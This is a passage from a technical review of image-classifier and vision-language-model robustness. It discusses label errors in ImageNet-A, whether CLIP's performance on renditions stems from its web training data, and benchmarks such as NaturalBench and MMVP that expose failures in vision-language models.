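On ImageNet-A, the two models agreed on 3,541 pictures, and their shared answer differed from the label on 14.80% of them, compared with 2.57% on relabelled ImageNet. The difference of 12.23 percentage points gives an estimate of 433 bad labels. The last column below compares the estimate for each set with PE-core G's error count, to show the largest share of its errors that bad labels could explain.

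| Test set | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the set | Share of PE-core G's errors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 433 | 5.8% | 78% |
| ImageNet-R | 456 | 1.5% | 43% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2,861 | 5.6% | 24% |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 436 | 2.3% | 20% |

If the ImageNet-A figure is right, a model that recognised everything would score about 94%, and PE-core G is nearly there.

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but I would not rely on that for ImageNet-A. Their method assumes that when two models agree, they are as reliable on the hard set as on ordinary photographs. Networks tend to share mistakes on ImageNet-A's pictures, so two models may well agree on a wrong answer more often there, which would make the estimate too high. But the models agreed on fewer than half of the pictures, and the estimate counts no label errors in the rest, which would make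 it too low. Li and colleagues dropped only 127 of the 7,500 pictures after their volunteers drew the boxes, but the volunteers knew the labels in advance and may have accepted doubtful ones. The true number of label errors could fall between Li's count and Volkov's estimate or outside that range, and someone would have to relabel the set to find out.

The uncertainty matters less for sketches. Even if every suspected wrong label in ImageNet-Sketch caused PE-core G to be marked wrong, about three quarters of its errors would have other causes.

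### What counts as closed

The best models have passed 90% accuracy on ImageNet-A, which is a rough estimate of human performance. That estimate is too uncertain to support a claim that the models see better than people. Average accuracy also doesn't show which pictures models and people get wrong, and a model that scores above 90% can still fail on a few hundred photographs that anyone would recognise.

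Volkov and colleagues' new labels allow a stricter test for renditions. They marked every rendition in the ImageNet validation set, which makes it possible to compare renditions and photographs from the same source, with the same 1,000 answers. Among pictures with a single label, 410 are renditions:

| Model | All single-label pictures | Renditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2, trained on labels | 88.8% | 79.0% | −9.8 |
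| DINOv3 | 89.0% | 81.7% | −7.3 |
| EVA-02 | 91.5% | 87.3% | −4.2 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 89.7% | 85.9% | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 75.6% | −2.3 |

All ten models in the study did worse on renditions. With only 410 pictures, sampling error is about 3.5 points either way, so GPT-5.4's drop could be due to chance, but the drops for DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2 are probably real. GPT-5.4's overall score is low partly because it answered in its own words, which the researchers then matched to the nearest class name. The gap for renditions has become small but hasn't closed, and it is smallest in models that learned from language.

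The gaps on other shifts may not be shrinking. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests classifiers on objects that appear without the things that usually surround them. With an ordinary linear probe, the accuracy gap between typical and atypical surroundings was 19.3 points for the first DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3, growing along with the pretraining data. Pasting objects into other pictures while training the probe cut DINOv3's gap to 6.0, but no such method removed it while the features stayed frozen. The gap can widen even when accuracy improves on both kinds of picture, if it improves faster on the typical ones. Still, DINO gained 13 points on ObjectNet between its second and third versions while becoming more dependent on an object's usual surroundings by this measure.

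*Xray-Visual Models* reports a similar problem outside the academic tests. The paper tested how well models match Instagram videos to related advertisements, using human judgements of similarity as the reference. The Perception Encoder's L version (PE-core L) scored 88.5 on matching ads to other ads, where 50 is chance, but only 56.1 on matching videos to ads. Meta's own encoder, trained on the company's social-media data, scored 67.0 on the second task. This is a retrieval task, and the comparison favours Meta's own encoder, but PE-core L's high scores on ImageNet-A (89.0%) and ImageNet-R (95.2%) did not predict its weak result on matching videos to ads.

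## Better generalisation or familiar data: why web-scale models do well

Models pretrained on the web might recognise sketches, toys and oddly framed photographs because training on so much data gives them features that work on new kinds of picture. Alternatively, the web may contain so many such images that the tests no longer differ much from the training data. In that case, ImageNet-R still measures a distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet-1K, but hardly does so for CLIP.

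In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues raised the possibility that web-scale models do well because the data is familiar. Pretraining on Instagram pictures helped models classify renditions, but they didn't count this in favour of pretraining, because Instagram contains renditions, which ImageNet excludes.

High test scores fit both explanations, so researchers have to control the training data to tell them apart. If models learn general features from larger datasets, a model trained on tens of millions of photographs and no drawings should still recognise drawings well. If familiarity explains the scores, that model should do about as badly on drawings as an ImageNet-trained network. The explanations also predict different scores on pictures unlike anything on the web, because familiarity can't help with those.

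### Data, captions or the loss function

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five of these differences: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text descriptions used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

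They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy one would expect from its ordinary ImageNet score. A curve $\beta$ fitted to ImageNet-trained models supplies the expected value:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Recht and colleagues collected ImageNet-V2, a new test set, by closely following ImageNet's procedure. Most ImageNet-trained models score about 12 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, while CLIP scores about 6 points lower. A CLIP model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 69% on ImageNet-V2. The curve for ImageNet-trained models predicts 63%, so the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points.

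Earlier work ruled out the number of images as the cause of effective robustness. Training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users wrote for 463,622 of ImageNet-1K's training photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on these captions with CLIP's method and another on the class labels of the same photographs. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness. Starting the caption-trained model from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

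These networks were weak, and captions might matter more in stronger ones. The best network trained on the original captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

Fang and colleagues also tried over a hundred wordings of the class descriptions, some with random words around the class name. A few raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate overall, and random guessing has the same effect. A ResNet-101 scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 25.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. If it guessed at random on 60% of the pictures, those scores would fall to about 30.5% and 10.1%. The caption-trained network had a similar ImageNet score to the guessing model but only 2.7% on sketches, so guessing would seem to add about 7 points of robustness.

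The contrastive loss didn't explain CLIP's advantage either. Several methods that train contrastively on ImageNet pictures without text gave little or no effective robustness.

Changing the training images did improve robustness. Fang and colleagues tested this with YFCC-15M, about 15 million Flickr pictures with English text. They trained a vision transformer on the pictures alone, by having it match differently altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of pictures whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. Both models were more robust than ImageNet-trained models of similar accuracy. The captions still supplied the labels for fine-tuning, but no language model was involved.

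Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images account for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They don't identify which property of the images matters, so the robustness could come from better generalisation or from familiar data. They also leave ImageNet-A out of some comparisons, because the plot of its accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bends sharply, which makes a fitted curve unreliable.

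DINOv3 nearly matches the best image-text model without using captions, which supports their conclusion about language, though captions make it much easier to assemble a varied training set. The result doesn't show that DINOv3 generalises to unfamiliar media, because its training pictures also came from the web.

*CLIMP* (2026) suggests that architecture can matter more than the amount of training data. It replaced CLIP's vision transformer with Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence, and trained the model on 12 million captioned pictures. On ImageNet-O, the Mamba model beat a CLIP transformer trained on a collection 167 times larger. But on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, a transformer with a different position encoding beat the Mamba models by one or two points. The evidence for the claim therefore comes mainly from tests on unknown objects, with little from renditions or hard photographs.

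### Removing the training images closest to the tests

LAION-400M is an open collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched it for pictures resembling the test sets. They computed a vector $\phi(x)$ for every picture with a CLIP model and compared pictures by cosine similarity. For a test picture $t$ and a training set $D$, the similarity of the closest training picture is

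$$s(t, D) = \max_{x \in D} \cos\big(\phi(t), \phi(x)\big)$$

They counted a test picture as having a near-duplicate if a training picture lay within a distance of 0.05.

| Test set | Pictures with a near-duplicate in LAION-400M | Pictures with a near-duplicate in ImageNet-1K's training set | Pictures whose closest match is in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 | 18 | 97.9% |
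| ImageNet-R | 297 | 104 | 87.9% |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 | 63.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 5 | 10 | 47.4% |
| ImageNet validation | 70 | 1,336 | 16.8% |

Copies of test pictures in the training data are too rare to explain the scores. Even for ImageNet-Sketch they make up only 3.1% of the test set. LAION-400M contains much closer matches for sketches and renditions than ImageNet-1K does, but more than half of the ImageNet-A pictures have their closest match in ImageNet-1K, although LAION-400M is about 300 times larger.

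CLIP does better on test pictures that closely match pictures in its training data. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches with the most distant matches and 69% of those with near-copies. This alone doesn't show that the matches caused the success, because people often draw common objects in standard ways, which makes close matches more likely and probably also makes the drawings easier to recognise.

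Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the matches and retrained CLIP:

1. For each test picture, they found the closest photograph in ImageNet-1K's training set.
2. They deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that photograph was.
3. They trained a small CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

After this pruning, the web pictures were no more similar to the test pictures than those in ImageNet-1K were. To save computing time, the team started from a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, with about 200 million pictures, and added the ImageNet-1K photographs.

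| Removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% | 23.33% | 43.99% |
| Matches for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% | 22.70% | 44.12% |
| Matches for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% | 23.44% | 45.08% |
| Matches for ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 68.85% | 50.25% | 72.44% | 22.99% | 44.43% |
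| Matches for any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% | 22.15% | 44.39% |

Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, to 44.78%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14% on sketches, about 31 points below the pruned CLIP. They conclude that close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's success.

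Their method leaves a large gap, which they acknowledge. Pruning may remove dog sketches that resemble a test sketch of a dog, but it leaves sketches of other animals and objects. A model could learn from those how ink lines relate to real things and apply this to dogs. The similarity measure comes from a CLIP model, so it could also miss some matches. A larger CLIP model gave similar results, but both models may miss the same matches.

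### Training on photographs alone

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, removed renditions as a whole instead of only the closest matches. The team first sorted about 200 million web pictures by medium. One annotator labelled 19,000 of them as natural, rendition or ambiguous, counting pictures that kept fine texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. The team then trained classifiers on these labels and kept only the pictures that the classifiers sorted with 98% precision, as measured on validation data.

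This produced 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions, and left out the other 64% of the collection as too uncertain. At the same threshold, only 0.4% of ImageNet-1K's training pictures were renditions. The classifiers also showed that the 2023 pruning had lowered the share of clear renditions only from 7.9% to 6.4%.

The team trained small CLIP models on several collections of about 57 million pictures. They tested them on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions, after removing pictures of the wrong kind from each test set. These are the average top-1 accuracies:

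| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Natural pictures, with 16 million swapped for renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on photographs. The ratio between their accuracies on renditions stayed at around 0.4 for most test sets as the training data varied from 4 million to 57 million pictures.

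The second row is the most convincing control. The random sample differs from the natural collection in many ways, since the filter also removed collages, pictures of text and other unclear cases. Swapping in 13 million renditions restores only one of the missing kinds of picture, yet recovers all the lost accuracy. Some of the gain could still come from the objects shown, because the team didn't check whether both collections show the same classes equally often.

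The two studies are compatible if a model needs only a modest number of renditions to learn what they look like. The 2024 results support this. When the team added renditions to fixed sets of natural pictures, models trained on the larger sets needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Training on photographs therefore helps a model recognise drawings, but training on renditions is much more efficient. Models trained only on renditions specialised in them and had limited accuracy on photographs.

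The result depends on what counts as a rendition. A realistic painting or a detailed computer render can keep enough texture to count as natural. Cleaning cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847, and flat drawings probably make up a larger share of those left, so the experiment tests drawings better than plush toys. On the uncleaned test sets, the model trained on natural pictures scored 21.98% and the one trained on the random sample scored 40.66%, a somewhat smaller gap than on the cleaned sets.

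Zimmerli and colleagues found that four large CLIP-style models with different training sets misclassified only 6.3% to 9.5% of the renditions in ImageNet-R. They take the narrow range as a sign that the ability to recognise renditions is largely independent of the training data. The findings above suggest another reading of this result. All four models trained on web pictures, which presumably included many renditions, so the comparison can't show how well such models would do without them.

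### Odd photographs are harder to separate

In the 2024 study, a model trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, as one trained on the full mixture. Renditions evidently aren't needed for that robustness. But the natural pictures may already include many animals in odd places and pans at odd angles, so the study doesn't settle why web-scale models do well on these sets.

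Nobody has a good way to remove photographs like ImageNet-A's from the training data, because they have little in common except that ResNet-50 misclassified them. Sketches are easier to filter out because people can agree on what a sketch is. The 2023 study also raises this problem. Its pruning for ImageNet-A removed only 0.14 million pictures and changed accuracy by a third of a percentage point. This rules out close matches in the training data as the explanation for the models' accuracy, but training on many cluttered scenes could still explain it.

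Two web collections of similar size can also lead to quite different results. The table gives scores for the same small CLIP design trained on OpenAI's private data and on LAION-400M:

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pictures | 63.38% | 31.44% | 42.32% |
| LAION-400M | 62.94% | 21.64% | 49.39% |

The OpenAI model is 10 points better on ImageNet-A and 7 points worse on sketches. The most likely cause is the mix of training images, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't released its training data. These retrained models are also all small, and nobody has repeated the experiments with a model that scores above 90% on ImageNet-A.

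### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

To test models on pictures unlike their training data, researchers can make pictures that nobody would post. Ordinary blur and noise no longer qualify, because web collections are full of blurry and noisy pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, applied six new distortions at five strengths to ImageNet validation photographs, which they grouped into 16 everyday categories:

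- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short coloured strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternating squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with stars, circles and squares.
- Stickers pastes on small patches cut from other photographs.

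The images in LAION-C are altered, so errors on them aren't natural failures, but the images do test whether web-scale models can handle something new. The Fréchet Inception Distance from the LAION collection is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for the older ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also cite the models' lower accuracy as evidence that LAION-C is less familiar. This evidence is weaker, because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying information.

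To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, they fine-tuned a large CLIP model on photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

Nineteen people classified the pictures after viewing each for 2.5 seconds. Guessing would score 6.25%.

| Observer | Average | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
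|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a very large vision transformer | 67.5% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| CLIP ViT-H, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 57.3% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
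| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

The best models beat the best person on average, which is evidence against the view that they only recognise familiar kinds of picture. Most of their lead comes from the bottom three distortions in the list above. At full strength, shapes and stickers hide over 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then use the visible background. People and models also tended to fail on different pictures.

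A distortion that is missing from the web can still resemble something in a model's training. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of a picture, a task similar to recognising an object partly covered by stickers. Li and colleagues suggest this may be why EVA models outperform others on covered objects.

The results don't show that web data makes models more robust to new distortions. Two mid-sized vision transformers in the study have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet (85.4% and 85.5%), but on LAION-C the one pretrained as a CLIP model on LAION pictures scored 36.4% and the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K with heavy augmentation scored 47.1%. The models use different patch and input sizes, so the comparison isn't clean, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that web pictures are the main source of this robustness.

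### Animals on unusual backgrounds

More data doesn't remove a spurious cue that is just as common in the new data. For example, most web pictures of cows probably show grass too.

The synthetic Waterbirds test shows birds against land or water backgrounds. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, it scored 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The background affects CLIP's answers even though it was trained on 400 million pictures.

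CounterAnimals, introduced in the 2024 paper *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, uses real photographs instead. It sorts animal photographs into a "common" group with usual backgrounds and a "counter" group with unusual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model in the 2024 study was more than 5 points less accurate on the counter group. The gap was about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a larger ViT-H/14.

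For those two models, however, the gap hardly changed when the researchers used a method that separates the animal from its background, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by masking regions of the picture and measuring how CLIP's answers change. It attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, the animal's size in the frame and confusion between similar species. An animal photographed in an unusual place may well also be further away or partly turned. CounterAnimals was also designed to challenge CLIP, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much backgrounds matter in ordinary use.

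CLIP seems to avoid some of ImageNet's spurious cues. *From What to How* (2025) compared CLIP with linear classifiers on pictures that contain a misleading cue but not the object. The cues included 50 already known for ImageNet classes. CLIP was more robust to these, and larger versions did better. But it did much worse than the linear classifiers when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine, or when the picture contained writing. A plausible explanation is that web data dilutes cues peculiar to ImageNet but keeps those that are common everywhere and adds new ones through captions.

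### Is covering more of the world enough?

Defenders of web-scale training can reply that wide coverage is a legitimate way to make a model robust. A museum sorting its drawings has no reason to care whether a model generalised from photographs or trained on millions of drawings. People also owe much of their ability to wide experience, although the boy in Hochberg and Brooks's study named outline drawings after learning the words from solid objects.

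The reply is good for uses that resemble the web. The mixing experiments even suggest that coverage can take little extra data, since a model trained on many photographs needs comparatively few renditions.

Broad training data helps less with pictures that rarely appear online or come from places the data missed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on French ones. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentation methods they tried helped much. Adding French storefronts to the training data would probably fix this, but only once someone had noticed the problem. Broad data also does little to stop models relying on cues that are common across the web, such as an object's usual surroundings. In the comparison of three DINO generations, the performance gap between objects in typical and atypical surroundings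 grew along with the training data.

The scores are also a poor guide to performance on a new kind of picture. A CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-R mixes what it learned from renditions with what it carries over from photographs. In the 2024 study, the team could separate the two only by leaving a whole medium out of the training data, which took about 8,000 GPU-hours for some 28 small models. Repeating that with billions of pictures would take far more computing time, so developers of the largest models can't easily find out how well they would handle a medium missing from their data.

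## Natural images that still defeat vision-language models

A vision-language model can correctly name everything in a photograph and still be wrong about which way a dog is facing. *NaturalBench* (2024) therefore defines a natural adversarial example for these models as an unaltered picture paired with a question that people answer easily and models get wrong. This definition excludes drawn puzzles and edited pictures.

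### From the image encoder to the answer

In most of these models, a small network called a projector connects the image encoder to the language model, both of them already trained. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, works like this:

1. CLIP's encoder computes a feature vector $h_j$ for each of the 576 patches in a picture of 336 by 336 pixels.
2. The projector converts each feature vector into one of the length that the language model uses for words. It has two layers, so $v_j = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_j)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.
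3. The language model processes these vectors along with the words of the question. It computes the probability of each possible next word, $p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$, adds a word to the answer and repeats.

Suppose a user asks whether the dog in a photograph faces left or right. The encoder may give nearly the same features to dogs facing either way, since captions seldom mention direction. If the features do differ, the projector may not have learned to convert the difference into a form that the language model connects with "left" and "right". Or the language model may receive usable information and still answer "right" because that answer was more common in its training. All three failures give the user the same wrong answer, so researchers need to test each part separately.

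### How NaturalBench finds its questions

The NaturalBench team started with Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with captions, and looked for pairs of photographs that existing models confuse. A contrastive model gives each photograph $i$ and caption $t$ a similarity $S(i,t)$. It matches two photographs to their captions correctly if both true combinations score higher than both false ones:

$$\min\{S(i_0,t_0),\, S(i_1,t_1)\} > \max\{S(i_0,t_1),\, S(i_1,t_0)\}$$

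If a photograph has a similarity of 0.31 to its own caption and 0.32 to the other one, the model has matched it to the wrong caption and the pair becomes a candidate. The team kept about 2,000 pairs on which both a CLIP model and BLIP-2, an early vision-language model that can score captions, made this error. Annotators then removed about 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs.

ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions alone. It was prompted to write one question whose answer is "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. Multiple-choice questions follow the same pattern, with options A and B in place of "yes" and "no".

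Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, so some of these questions didn't work. One asked whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, and the answer was "yes" for both photographs. Two annotators therefore answered every question for each photograph, with "unanswerable" as a third option, and the team kept a question only if both annotators gave the expected answer. ChatGPT had up to three more tries at replacing the rejected questions. The annotators worked about 500 hours at $14 an hour, for a total of about $7,000.

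The team repeated the procedure on DOCCI, whose captions are more than 100 words long. The English part of the benchmark has 1,900 groups of two photographs and two questions, which gives 7,600 photograph-question pairs. Another 2,400 pairs are in Chinese and Hindi.

The benchmark isn't adversarially filtered in the strict sense used for ImageNet-A, because nobody ran the candidate questions through a vision-language model and kept the ones it got wrong. But the selection still isn't neutral. BLIP-2 helped choose the Flickr30K pairs and is also one of the tested models, and many of the others use some version of CLIP as their encoder. Human scores benefit from the annotators' veto, much as they did on ImageNet-A.

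### Why each question has two photographs

Models can answer the questions in many older benchmarks without seeing the images. In MME, for example, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. The NaturalBench team fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without images, on half the questions and answers in each of six popular benchmarks. On the other half, it scored far better than chance and sometimes matched a LLaVA-1.5 model trained with the images. When fine-tuned the same way on NaturalBench, GPT-3.5 scored at chance.

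The pairing is responsible for this. In a group of yes/no questions, the correct answers are:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | yes | no |
| Question 2 | no | yes |

A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer to question 1 both times, so it is right exactly once. It never gets both photographs right for any question. The team reports four scores: the share of single answers that are right, the share of questions answered correctly for both photographs, the share of photographs with both questions right, and the share of groups with all four answers right. Here is how some simple strategies would do:

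| Strategy | Single answers | Same question, both photographs | Same photograph, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for every answer | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2, whatever the photograph | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Be right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors | 90% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

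The strategy in the third row answers every question about photograph 1 correctly and every question about photograph 2 incorrectly, so it scores 50% without using either photograph. Grouping questions by photograph therefore isn't enough. Guessing by coin flip gets all four answers right with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The team tested 55 models, including two from 2025 in the current version of the paper. The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the single-answer score raised to the fourth power. A model would get this score on whole groups if its errors were independent.

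| Who answered | Year of model | Single answers | Same question, both photographs | All four | All four, if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | 2024 | 79.9% | 61.3% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
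| GPT-4V | 2023 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 26.2% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 2023 | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| *Guessing* | – | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

o3 trails people by 11 points on single answers, and scoring by whole groups magnifies that gap to 37 points. The model gets about one in seven single answers wrong, while people get one in forty wrong. The human figures come from only three annotators, who had no part in checking the questions.

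The older models score well below the last column, and the two from 2025 roughly match it. LLaVA-1.5 often gave the same answer for both photographs, a pattern of errors that causes whole groups to fail. The match for o3 doesn't prove that this tendency is gone, because groups also differ in difficulty, which raises the score. But the tendency seems to lower the newer models' scores much less.

Each question is tagged with the skills it needs, from a list of 27. Orientation (which way something faces) was harder than other spatial relations such as near and far. Abstract attributes such as "helpful" were harder than colour or size. GPT-4o also had trouble with comparisons, such as whether two people are looking in the same direction.

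### A preference for "yes"

The team tested how much of the failure comes from a general preference for some answers, such as "yes" or "B". A model gives each of two answers $a_0$ and $a_1$ a probability, and it normally picks the more probable one. More generally, it picks $a_0$ if

$$P(a_0 \mid q, i) - P(a_1 \mid q, i) > \tau$$

with the threshold $\tau$ at 0. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the photograph where "yes" is right and 0.70 for the one where it is wrong. The differences are 0.90 and 0.40, so it answers "yes" both times. With $\tau$ at 0.6 it would get both right.

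Choosing $\tau$ separately for each question so that the two answers had to differ raised GPT-4o's score for both photographs from 65.0% to 94.0%. A similar adjustment for whole groups raised GPT-4o's score from 40.5% to 75.6% and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%.

Part of this gain comes from making the task easier. Once a model must give different answers for the two photographs, a random guess gets both right half the time instead of a quarter. For a whole group, a random guess is right one time in six, because there are six ways to choose which two of the four answers are "yes". The adjustment also can't be used in practice, since a user with one photograph doesn't know that some other photograph has the opposite answer.

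Still, for 94% of the questions, GPT-4o put relatively more probability on "yes" for the photograph where "yes" was right. Some information about the difference between the photographs had therefore reached the end of the model, but its final answer didn't reflect it. An encoder that couldn't tell the photographs apart would not produce this result.

### Pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, attribute more of the failures to the encoder. They searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web pictures, for "CLIP-blind pairs". The two pictures in such a pair have CLIP vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but their vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, have a similarity below 0.6.

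The team compared the paired images by eye and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences in 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. In the resulting benchmark, MMVP, both images in a pair have the same question and options but different correct answers, according to *ESC* (2026). A model has to answer both correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 and the other open models scored below chance. GPT-4V and Gemini scored above chance but far below people, GPT-4V by more than 50 points. The human figure counts single questions, though, while models had to answer both questions in a pair correctly. If people's errors were independent, they would get about 92% of pairs right.

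Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint, and the state an object is in. They then tested ten contrastive models on 15 pairs per pattern, where the model had to match two pictures to two short descriptions:

| Contrastive model | Weights | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy | Pairs matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.43 billion | 75.5% | 19.3% |
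| SigLIP, 224-pixel version | 0.88 billion | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14, 224-pixel version | 0.99 billion | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 5.04 billion | 82.0% | 33.3% |

More data and bigger networks helped with only two patterns, colour and an object's state. The largest model has five times as many weights as the DFN model and does no better. But each pattern has only 15 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by 6.7 points, and the scores for individual patterns are very noisy.

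To link these failures to vision-language models, the team compared scores across the nine patterns. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly where CLIP did, with correlations above 0.7. The encoder may be passing on its weaknesses, or some patterns may be harder for any model, and nine data points can't separate the two explanations.

The search also biases the results because it selected pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fails to tell apart and DINOv2 separates. Models built on ViT-L/14 therefore start at a disadvantage, and DINOv2 starts with an advantage. This bias matters when judging the proposed remedy of mixing DINOv2's features into LLaVA. Mixing improved the answers on MMVP, but larger shares of DINOv2 made the model worse at following instructions, with a sharp drop at 87.5%. Alternating the patch vectors of the two encoders avoided most of that loss.

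"Blind" is also a strong word for a similarity of 0.95. The invented vectors (10, 1.6) and (10, −1.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, yet the second number alone is enough to separate them perfectly. A small difference between two feature vectors may be enough if the rest of the model has learned to use it. CLIP-blind pairs therefore show where CLIP gives little weight to a visible difference, but they don't prove that the difference is missing from its features.

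### Worse at naming things than the encoder inside

Vision-language models can do poorly even at ordinary image classification. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tested ten of them on ImageNet and three smaller datasets in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* When the prompt listed all 1,000 ImageNet class names, GPT-4 Turbo classified 60.6% of the images correctly, Gemini Pro 56.0% and Claude 3 Opus 51.1%. EVA-G, a contrastive model, got 79.2%.

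LLaVA-1.5 allows a more direct comparison because it is known to use CLIP's image encoder. The 7-billion-parameter version got 22.8% accuracy when it answered freely. Scoring every class name by its probability, adjusted for how likely the name was without the picture, raised that to 47.6%. CLIP's image encoder, used with CLIP's own text encoder instead of LLaVA's language model, got 74.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the place where the information goes missing:

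- A linear probe on the language model's last layer reached 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for a classifier trained directly on CLIP's features. Most of the information had come through.
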